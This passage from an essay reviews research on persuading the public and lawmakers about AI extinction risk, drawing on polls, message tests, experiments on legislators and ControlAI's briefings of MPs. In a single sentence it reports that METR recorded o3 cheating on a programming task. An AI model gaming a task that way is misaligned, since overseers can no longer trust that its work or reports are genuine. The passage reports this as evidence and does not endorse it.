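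The first poll listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 kept it the same. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments for the main poll of 500 people, in which 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

A split as uneven as 21 to seven would happen only about once in 80 tries if people were equally likely to move either way. The drop in the first poll was therefore probably real, but the polls do not show that the counterarguments caused it, because AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see them or not, and the first poll had only 40 participants. That explanation is still plausible, because the counterarguments were presented without replies, and in O'Keefe's review of two-sided messages, objections weakened a message only when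 they went unanswered. The polls are a reason for speakers to prepare answers to the objections, but not a reason to hide them.

The 1.3-point rise in the main poll may not mean much either. One of the eleven texts was a control, framed as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, whose only actual claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven. It did poorly at raising estimates, but two of the real arguments did worse. Much of the movement was evidently noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because they could not select the same number twice.

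The text about expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. It said that experts give substantial credence to human extinction, citing 5% as an example. Before reading anything, the median participant had put the risk at 11% and the average estimate was 24%, so one reader of the results suggested that 5% had reassured many people. If that is right, the figure could still raise the estimate of a skeptic who starts at 1%, so a speaker should find out the listener's own estimate before quoting the experts'.

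Arguments about people losing control of their own activity, such as by building catastrophic tools or causing change that comes too fast, raised risk estimates more than arguments about AI as a new kind of agent. The case for alignment risk relies mostly on arguments about AI as an agent. The main poll had only about 45 people per text, so the ranking could easily differ in another sample.

At a Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes drawing out the argument and raising counterarguments for Soares to answer, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the average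 estimate of the risk among 89 attendees rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimate and six lowered it.

The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
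| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All these groups started from similar estimates, so the experts' estimates could have changed as much as the newcomers'. The experts had probably heard Soares's arguments before and learned little from hearing them again. The fall among experts came from just two people, too few to show that the event made experts more doubtful.

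The study had no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the paper. Attendees who had just listened to him for an hour may have felt pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and they would include anyone who walked out unconvinced. The answer options also exaggerate small changes. Someone who moved from 59% to 61% would have switched from the "40–60%" option to "60–80%", which the researchers counted as a rise of 20 points.

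One result from the event is encouraging for people who brief skeptics. Attendees' starting estimates did not significantly predict whether they would change them, and 43% of attendees started below 40%. But all of them had chosen to attend an evening event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the result may not apply to skeptics who would not have gone.

### Choosing between messages

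The strongest claims against the extinction frame come from a test by the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI risk. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would most motivate them to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and, last, existential risk.

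The researchers used best-worst scoring, also called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, drawn at random, and the participant picked the most compelling and the least compelling of the four. The simplest way to turn such choices into a score is:

Score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

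With this many people and questions, each message appears about 3,500 times. If participants chose a message as the most compelling 1,400 times and the least compelling 500 times, its score would be (1,400 − 500)/3,500, or about 0.26. If they chose it equally often as the most and least compelling, it would score zero.

Best-worst questions have the advantage of forcing people to choose, whereas many people asked to rate each message from 1 to 5 give everything a 4 or a 5. But every choice of a best message comes with a choice of a worst one, so the scores must average zero. Some theme has to finish first and another last, whether all six would prompt people to contact their representatives or none would.

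The scores therefore measure which messages people prefer, not whether the messages changed anyone's mind. Measuring persuasion would require a control group, but everyone in the Seismic test saw a mixture of messages.

Participants also had to predict their own behavior, and the test did not check whether they followed through. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field trial, which avoids this problem. Researchers ran urgent and polite versions of Facebook advertisements for local climate events, reaching more than 350,000 people, to see which drew more engagement.

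The study also has smaller problems. Each theme had three messages, so one bad message could pull down a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. Existential risk came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary says it did worst in every demographic group. And although jobs did best overall, people in the researchers' focus groups rarely connected their own job worries with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

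Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the extinction frame might fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that no experiment has shown that these mechanisms affect how people respond to AI messages. The first explanation fits poorly with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because people who dismissed any mention of extinction should not have become more worried after reading five headlines about it.

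Online search records show what people look up without relying on them to predict their own behavior. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through several years of prominent warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with a surge of searches about suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that a single death raised public interest in regulation more than years of open letters did, though search traffic follows the news and does not show what people then believed or did.

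In a later randomized trial, Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies social movements, tested how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. In the results, released in March 2026, environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

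The trial is better evidence than the Seismic test because it was preregistered and recorded an action. Its main weakness is that the index is hard to interpret. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index scores the harms relative to one another. If so, extinction's score of 14 shows only that it did worse than the other harms. It doesn't show how many people the extinction message would move to act, or whether reading it was better than reading nothing.

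Social Change Lab planned to test eight versions of the message, according to its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors fund research projects. If the trial followed that plan, about 430 people read each version. That is enough to distinguish the highest-ranked harms from the lowest, but perhaps not harms ranked next to each other. Social Change Lab also warned in the proposal that messages that work in a controlled setting may not mobilize people outside it.

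The two rankings place extinction similarly but differ on most other harms. Jobs came first in the American test but well behind environmental harms in the British one. The tests used different lists of harms and ran in different countries, amid different news. Participants in the British trial wrote more angry comments about child safety during the peak week of a scandal over Grok, a chatbot that had produced sexualized images of real people. A ranking of near-term harms may therefore go out of date within months.

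A near-harm frame also persuades people of something other than alignment risk. Someone who signs a petition because data centers use too much water has not accepted that an AI system might pursue goals its developers did not intend. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the resulting laws could help anyway. Public anger over chatbots and suicide might lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against a dangerous future model. They concede that such a campaign could just as easily end with age limits on chatbots. Whether the campaign reduces alignment risk therefore depends on which law passes, and a speaker who wants a legislator to understand that risk still has to explain it.

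### Concern and action

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to reconcile these results. In two preregistered experiments, 14,779 British adults talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. The model discussed a neutral topic with the control group and tried to persuade the other groups to sign one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, animal welfare and child poverty. The researchers measured whether people supported the petition more after the conversation, and whether they signed it with their name and email address.

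The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. However, the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was effective at changing attitudes, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest increase among the eight strategies.

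The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, and increased signing mainly among those who had. A conversation could therefore persuade doubters without getting them to sign.

The AI studies fall into the same two groups:

| Study | What the extinction message competed with | What the researchers measured | How it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | No headlines | Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe | Raised it |
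| Johanna | A control group and gentler articles | Perceived level of existential risk | Fearful version raised it most |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Messages on five other themes | Which message people said would move them to act | Last |
| Social Change Lab | Other harms from AI | Willingness to act | Last |

A message about extinction can raise concern about extinction and still be a poor way to get people to sign petitions. The studies also used different comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi tested extinction headlines against no headlines at all, which are much easier to outperform than a message about children.

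This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it on AI messages. The petitions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments concerned other causes, and the versions differed in how the model argued, not in which harm it emphasized. Fifteen versions are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The true correlation in the first experiment could plausibly be as high as 0.5, which would mean that messages good at changing attitudes are often good at prompting action too.

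If the pattern does hold for AI, rankings of messages by willingness to act would mostly describe people who already worry about AI and need a reason to do something. A skeptic's attitude has to change first, so studies that measure concern are more relevant to persuading skeptics. Those studies don't support the view that ordinary people reject a warning simply because it mentions extinction.

### Why some people rejected the 2023 statement

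In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In an early American poll by the research organization Rethink Priorities, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. A researcher sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a colleague checked the sorting. One comment could fall under several themes:

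| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common objection was to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics. Many people wrote that AI was not as serious, and some of them added that they did not much like AI. A person can think AI is less serious than those threats and still support regulation. The signatories presumably mentioned nuclear war to convey the scale of the danger, but the comparison gave these readers something to disagree with. A speaker who says that AI "could cause a catastrophe" without listing other catastrophes avoids that argument.

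Other people raised climate change, which the statement had not mentioned. Among respondents who disagreed, 43.3% of those younger than the median age said other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older half. Rethink Priorities found this difference in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming. It may help explain why environmental harms did so well in the British trial, since people who think climate change is more urgent than AI can oppose a data center over its energy use without changing their priorities.

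The people who thought AI was not a threat *yet* often treated that as enough reason not to worry now. This assumes there will be time to respond once the danger becomes obvious. A speaker could accept their view of current systems and discuss how long it takes to pass a law or develop a reliable safety test. Their view of current systems is also dated. One respondent in 2023 argued that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not even take down a text message reliably. That argument is much weaker in 2026, when AI models finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

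Some other objections rested on factual mistakes, such as the belief that a program can only do what its programmers told it to. METR's record of o3 cheating on its programming task is direct evidence against that belief. Rethink Priorities did not test whether correcting such mistakes changes anyone's overall view. It warns that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions, or may still object after a speaker has answered the reason they gave. The respondents were volunteers from an online survey site, and the percentages are not weighted to represent the country.

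The recurring themes did not include the suspicion that AI companies spread extinction warnings as a sales pitch, or the fear that regulation would help China. Both are common in arguments among journalists and politicians, so a briefing designed around the public's objections in 2023 could miss the ones an official is most likely to raise.

### From the public to officials

The mobilization studies measure what citizens do to influence officials, such as signing a petition or writing to a representative. Extinction ranked low in those studies, which predicts that few voters will write to a legislator about it. That may affect what she does, but it does not predict how she will respond to the argument herself. Her own decisions are also harder than signing a petition, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the actions they tested were fairly easy and the results may not extend to harder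 ones.

Legislators may also respond differently to messages about job losses. These messages presumably appeal to readers partly because they imagine losing their own jobs. An official is more likely to weigh the lost jobs against the growth that AI companies promise, and may have constituents who work at a data center.

The finding about distraction is even less certain to carry over to decision makers. Hoes and Gilardi's participants could worry about extinction and biased algorithms at the same time, but a committee with three hearings left has to choose what to cover. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as humanlike, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. An official who cares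 about present harms could therefore accept the experiments and still object to spending a hearing on extinction.

The audience's familiarity with the arguments may matter more than how the message is framed. At Harvard, newcomers moved by about 12 points and people who already knew the arguments well moved by about three. A new member of a legislature might respond like a newcomer, while a minister's technology adviser will have heard the case many times and probably needs new evidence. However, the Harvard groups were small and wanted to hear the talk, so the pattern may not hold for officials, who attend many talks they did not ask for.

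Officials also have a professional reason to listen that most survey participants lack. Governments plan for wars, epidemics and floods that may never come, and a minister who ignored a credible warning would have to answer for it. An extinction message could therefore be more effective with lawmakers than with their constituents. The campaign group ControlAI, which leads with extinction, has persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures in public, a result that would have been hard to predict from a score of 14 out of 100.

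## Experiments on legislators and officials

Some researchers have run experiments on officials themselves, which is hard because there are few officials, most ignore surveys, and an assistant may answer for those who respond. Most of these experiments also deal with subjects such as veterans' benefits or tax collection, not AI. Their advantage is that several recorded what officials did in office, such as adding their names to a bill.

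### Getting a legislator's attention

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each email offered information and an invitation to a webinar on AI policy. Some told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information with fact sheets, and the control version only described the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition, for instance with China, or ethics.

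The researchers counted clicks on the story or fact sheet, registrations for the webinar and attendance at it. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control version and stories raised it by 34%, so the two did about equally well. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. Legislators of both parties showed as much interest in ethics as in competition.

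The trial measured clicks, which show attention, but not whether the emails changed what legislators thought about AI. In many offices an assistant probably did the clicking. But unlike paid survey participants, these legislators were free to ignore the message. The trial suggests that a speaker will attract about as many listeners by opening with a specific case as by opening with data.

The experiment is weaker evidence about alignment risk, because its emails dealt with competition and ethics and went out about a year before the release of ChatGPT. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to respond, which suggests that the subject's novelty helped. AI is no longer new to state lawmakers, who are introducing bills on it by the thousands, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). Legislators in legislatures with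 more staff and longer sessions also responded much more, so those with the least access to expert help were the hardest to reach.

### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, tested whether officials change their minds when they see the evidence. He showed American local and state policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates, including rent control and genetically modified crops. Some of the findings were likely to be unwelcome to Democrats, and others to Republicans. Lee compared officials who had seen the findings with those who had not, and also compared officials' answers before and after they saw them.

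Officials changed their beliefs to fit the evidence better whether or not it suited their party, and their policy preferences changed too. Those who start out furthest from the experts' view have the most room to move. Lee suggests that officials may have a reason to get the facts right that ordinary voters lack, because officials' mistakes affect their constituents. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's code and got nearly identical results. That makes a calculation error unlikely, but it does not show that a new group of officials would respond the same way.

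*The Role of Evidence in Politics*, published in 2019 by Martin Baekgaard, Julian Christensen and colleagues, describes an experiment with 954 Danish politicians. The researchers gave them figures on how satisfied people were with two providers of a public service, such as two schools, and asked which provider had done better. When one provider was public and the other private, politicians tended to misread figures that contradicted their views about privatization. Politicians who received more figures relied even more on their existing attitudes, although the researchers had expected more evidence to reduce this bias.

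This is stronger evidence of bias than most experiments provide. A politician who believes in private schools may reasonably doubt a survey that favors public ones, but that belief doesn't affect which of two numbers is higher.

The two studies set different tasks, which may explain much of the apparent conflict. Lee told officials what experts had concluded and measured whether they moved toward it. Baekgaard and colleagues gave politicians raw figures and checked whether they drew the right conclusion themselves. The same official could misread a table whose result they disliked and still accept an expert's summary of it.

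The topics also differed. The role of private companies in public services is one of the main issues dividing left from right, and many of the Danish politicians had presumably campaigned on it. An American official can change their mind about genetically modified crops without giving up a general view of what government is for. Because the studies differed in task, topic and country, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most.

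Both results favor AI briefings that state in one sentence what a test found and support it with a few figures. Ten pages of test results give a skeptical official more chances to find something that fits what they already think. This matters more if the official's party has already taken a side.

Officials may also respond differently to good and bad news. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied policymakers and development workers at workshops held by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They report that participants changed their estimates of a program's effect more when a study's results were better than expected than when they were worse. Participants also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were.

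Officials might accept good news about a policy, such as evidence that a particular safety test catches deceptive models, more readily than a warning about alignment risk, which is mostly bad news. The same tendency could make them too quick to believe that existing safeguards are enough. This tendency may not carry over to AI, though, because Vivalt and Coville's participants worked in international development and probably wanted its programs to succeed.

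### Briefings that changed what legislators did

In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) tested briefings in an unnamed state legislature. As an intern for the bipartisan Veterans Caucus, he arranged to brief 76 members of the lower house individually. For each member he randomly selected four of 16 pending bills about veterans. He explained the problem each bill addressed, the current law, the proposed change and the cost, and left a short printed report. One report explained that courses in military officer training counted toward a limit on credit hours, which could cost a student two semesters of scholarship money. Exempting them would cost the state more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer told the legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

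Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had heard about from him and 8.1% of those they had not. Cosponsors publicly add their names to a bill, so this is a public commitment rather than a survey answer. But conditions were unusually favorable, because legislators knew little about the bills and hardly anyone else was trying to tell them more. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had abolished its committee on veterans' affairs a few years earlier. By contrast, legislators hear about AI from companies, campaigners and their own party.

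One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which the briefings pointed out to about 20 legislators. Of these, 62% cosponsored the bill and 76% voted for it, compared with 78% and 93% of the others. The sponsor had fixed the error before the vote, so some of the briefed legislators apparently stayed wary of a problem that no longer existed. Zelizer warns against reading too much into a single bill that he picked out afterwards. If the pattern is real, an AI bill could lose support over a mistake in its first draft even after the mistake is fixed, because opponents can brief legislators too.

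The briefings mainly affected legislators who often cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. Those who rarely did so hardly changed in either direction, so there was no sign that briefings hardened their opposition. In the journal version, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer concludes that the information polarized the legislature, because likely supporters signed on as cosponsors and unlikely ones did not. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than for the overall effect, because the pattern was statistically significant when he measured legislators' similarity from bills in the same session, but not when he used the previous session's bills.

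Zelizer's conclusion can be reconciled with the finding that people with opposing views move in parallel, because a legislator either cosponsors a bill or does not. Suppose legislators sign when their support for a bill reaches 60 on a 100-point scale, and a briefing adds five points to everyone's support. A legislator who starts at 57 will sign, while one who starts at 30 will not. Their opinions have moved equally, but they appear to have moved apart in the public record. Judging AI briefings by counting signatures would therefore miss any skeptics who became somewhat less skeptical but did not sign.

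Briefings also influenced legislators who had not attended them. Many legislators shared offices, and Zelizer repeated the trial the following year to study the effect on officemates. A legislator whose officemate had been briefed on a bill became more likely to cosponsor it, and this effect was nearly 80% as large as the effect of being briefed directly. The officemate effect appeared only for bills that reached the floor, which suggests that legislators asked a colleague when they had to vote.

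In another of Zelizer's experiments, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed randomly selected bills at its meetings. Legislators normally gave bills from the other party less support than their voting records would predict. Discussion nearly eliminated this gap and increased cosponsorship most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Discussion among colleagues from both parties may therefore be more useful than briefing each skeptic privately, although the experiment did not compare the two methods.

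### The same information from a different person

The effect of a briefing can depend on who gives it. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, returned to the same legislature a year after the first trial. They randomly assigned 81 members to meet the Veterans Caucus staffer, a citizen advocate, or neither. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature and had strong relationships there. He and the staffer presented the same information in legislators' offices.

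The staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 4 percentage points, after adjusting for the mix of bills in each group. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect. Because the meetings were assigned at random, the difference is unlikely to reflect which legislators each of them saw. Camp and colleagues conclude that nonpartisan staff may have a credibility advantage over outsiders, as the source-reliability model would predict. In that model, legislators learn little from an unreliable advocate's praise because he would praise the bill whatever its merits.

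The trial compared only one staffer with one advocate, however, and one of them may have been better at explaining bills. The staffer had also given the briefings the year before and, according to the dissertation, was Zelizer himself. So the trial compared one of its own researchers, who had already practiced on much the same audience, with an outsider.

In three more trials in a Northeastern state, professional lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators research on student aid and other education funding and asked for a supportive tweet. Each trial covered around 200 legislators. None found an effect either, and in the last one no legislator tweeted. Emails are easy to ignore, so these results are weaker evidence about credibility than those from the face-to-face trial.

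Camp and colleagues also describe two lobbying experiments by other researchers. In one, a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. In the other, lobbyists changed legislators' positions by taking the legislators' staff to dinner, but not by meeting the staff in the capitol building.

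An AI company that describes the dangers of its own products is more like the advocate than the staffer. So is a campaign group, although ControlAI has had some success with British lawmakers. If the staffer's advantage came from neutrality, a good way to reach skeptical legislators is through people they already rely on for impartial research, such as the staff of the House of Lords Library. Those researchers will add counterarguments, which should not be a problem if the speaker's evidence is sound.

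### Evidence that leads to a policy

Cosponsoring a bill does not necessarily change policy. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, followed the effects of research further, in experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, they found that mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations and changed their beliefs when they heard them. The mayors valued larger studies more, which is more encouraging than the neglect of uncertainty that Vivalt and Coville found, but they did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

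In the other experiment, the researchers told mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters, which is a large effect on policy for a single piece of information.

Reminder letters are also among the easiest policies to propose, because they are simple, bring in money, and few people have strong feelings about them. Mandatory testing of AI models would impose costs on powerful companies and need a legislative majority, and its main benefit would be the absence of a disaster. The Brazilian result is a good argument for bringing officials a specific measure that they have the power to adopt, with evidence that it works, but it is a poor guide to how many of them will adopt a costly one.

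### What turns AI into a party matter

Officials who associate a claim with the other party may reject it for that reason, and more evidence may not change their minds. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined how AI began to become a partisan issue in American state legislatures. They surveyed 129 legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied the debates over AI laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022.

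Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to general questions. Of the legislators, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait. Given a choice between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the one that called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over the one that said they would be easy to address. About 45% of all the legislators would support requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, with no clear difference between the parties.

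The parties differed much more on who should act and on some uses of AI. Two thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were 31 percentage points less supportive of building up the government's own capacity and expertise in AI. The legislators also said whether the risks of particular uses outweighed the benefits:

| Use of AI | Democrats who saw more risk than benefit | Republicans who saw more risk than benefit |
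|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Policing | 51% | 18% |
| Automation of jobs | 30% | 18% |
| Personalized recommendations, as on social media | 53% | 48% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

Only about 2% of the legislators who received the survey answered it, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the survey could easily have missed a real 10-point gap between the parties. Their apparent agreement is therefore less certain than the large gaps over weapons and policing.

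Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can trigger a party split: how people describe the problem, which remedy they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area the issue falls into. A 2019 Idaho bill on algorithms that estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial shows how much the description matters. Supporters first argued that these tools could be racially biased. One legislator denied any such bias. A representative of the state's criminal defense lawyers called it "a theoretical potential problem" and said the unfairness of the existing bail system was real.

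People who doubt alignment risk often make the same objection, that a speculative danger distracts from an actual one. The bill's Republican sponsor responded by changing the subject to transparency. He said that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave each factor, and that the public should at least be able to see inside it. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union also described a lawsuit over algorithms that Idaho had used in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance program. That example interested some legislators who had opposed the bill, perhaps because it had already happened in their own state.

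The bill passed unanimously, but only after the sponsor weakened it by dropping a requirement to show that the tools were free of bias. It passed partly because it had the support of a trade association for the bail industry, which loses business when courts release more people without bail.

In Illinois, agreement between the parties depended on the remedy. Both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required some of these employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it carried no penalties. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement was partly an illusion, because Democrats may have seen the mild law as a first step and Republicans as a way to avoid anything stronger.

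In 2021, a Colorado bill on insurance companies' use of AI passed on a party-line vote. Insurers and business groups testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other, but no academics testified. In 2022, another Colorado bill, which paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools, passed with some Republican support. Six academics spoke or submitted testimony for that bill, and only two witnesses opposed it.

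In the survey, legislators of both parties ranked academics second among seven groups to consult on AI's ethical and social effects. But the four cases don't establish that academics keep AI bills bipartisan. One Colorado bill restricted private companies and the other restricted the government, and Republicans generally find restrictions on government easier to support. The four cases also include only bills that became law, so they leave out any that a party split killed.

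None of these laws concerned AI systems that escape human control, and the survey's reported results do not cover that danger. The findings still suggest how to present alignment risk to a bipartisan committee. A speaker could describe it as a new technical problem in which developers cannot fully explain or predict what their systems do, and bring an independent academic to explain the tests. Required risk assessments would be a safer proposal than a new agency, which Republicans may oppose even if they accept that the risk is real.

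Such a presentation depends on AI not yet being a party issue, but it has become more of one over time. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, collected 32 final votes on state AI bills from 2019 to 2022. Early votes showed little party division. By the last year, the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote on other subjects, though with so few bills, one or two could shift a year's average. Democrats were more likely to support consumer protection bills, while votes on economic development bills showed no clear party pattern.

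In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi said that party differences were still slight because politicians of both parties wanted data centers and investment. He also thought legislators were treating AI as a fairly normal policy problem, and that conversations about its broader effects on society had "been pushed to the side." If he is right, many legislators had yet to consider the case for alignment risk. A first briefing would then be well timed, because people are easier to persuade before they have a firm opinion.

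That opportunity may be closing, at least in the United States. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI Safety," and spoke about opportunity instead. President Trump has since called fears of AI destroying the world a hoax. A Republican legislator who takes alignment risk seriously now has to disagree with the party's leader, something Lee's officials did not have to do when they changed their minds about rent control.

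The other side is also organizing along party lines. In March 2026, Axios reported that Democratic state lawmakers across the country were sharing bill language and notes on industry lobbying in a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators." Meanwhile, political committees that want lighter regulation were spending record amounts against state candidates who supported tougher rules. Legislators who fear being targeted next have a reason to avoid the subject, even if the evidence is good.

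## Reports from briefings with lawmakers

Campaigners who warn lawmakers that AI could escape human control have published their own accounts of how lawmakers respond. The experiments on officials did not test this warning. The most detailed accounts come from ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Its staff meet British lawmakers, explain why some experts fear AI could cause human extinction, and ask the lawmakers to sign a public statement.

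García Martínez briefed more than 70 lawmakers between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, and one in three signed ControlAI's statement, according to her 2025 article *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. MPs and parliamentary staffers had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction," she recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. That article, written by supporters of the campaign, puts the share of briefed lawmakers who signed at about 48.5%.

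### From one in three to almost one in two

The two rates cover different periods and count different people. The first is the share of all the lawmakers García Martínez had met by May 2025. The second runs to May 2026 and excludes lawmakers who already supported the campaign or who signed before or without a meeting. These exclusions are reasonable, since a briefing cannot win over someone who has already signed.

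Most of the rise probably came from the later meetings. Published meeting counts suggest that ControlAI had briefed roughly 126 to 160 lawmakers. If a third of the first 70 signed, at least about 60% of the rest must have signed to bring the overall rate to 48.5%.

García Martínez says the first ten signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters seemed to be taking a bigger risk. Once 40 or 50 lawmakers had signed, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and more constituents were emailing their MPs about the subject. She also thinks sexualized deepfakes and the pace of AI development made lawmakers more receptive. Some of the first 70 may have signed after she published her original figure. For these reasons, the higher rate is weak evidence that the briefing itself became more persuasive.

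The same arithmetic implies that briefings persuaded only about 60 to 80 of the 125 signatories, though this estimate is rough because some meetings may have included several lawmakers. lgonza attributes five to ten signatures to constituents' emails alone. Many of the other signatories presumably followed a colleague's example, much as legislators in Zelizer's trial cosponsored bills after their officemates received briefings.

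### Inside a briefing

A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. Between 80% and 85% of the lawmakers in the first group knew AI mainly from occasionally using a chatbot, and few had staff with time to research it. García Martínez expects that if she began by telling them AI might cause human extinction, they would ask how, and that an adviser from a campaign group would lack the authority to convince them.

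She instead quotes the 2023 statement on extinction risk and hands over the list of people who signed it. She explains who the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lawmakers sometimes notice Bill Gates's name themselves. If they seem surprised, she says that she was too and that she wondered what was worrying these people, which leads into her explanation.

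This opening relies on the lawmaker's existing respect for eminent scientists. In the source-reliability model, the lawmaker can now judge people with long public records as well as an unfamiliar briefer. But because the list also includes executives, some lawmakers object that technology companies are exaggerating the risk to attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern and replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to issue similar warnings.

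García Martínez then compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, and drug companies have to test a medicine before selling it. If AI is comparable, its developers should have to meet safety standards too. A lawmaker who disagrees must argue either that the existing standards are excessive or that AI is different, so she quickly learns what the disagreement is about. She keeps the examples short because the conversation can drift to bridges or medicines.

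The comparison starts from a premise nearly every legislator accepts, and it supports regulation without requiring them to believe AI could cause extinction. A lawmaker might therefore sign because they think companies should test their products, while giving little thought to whether AI could kill everyone.

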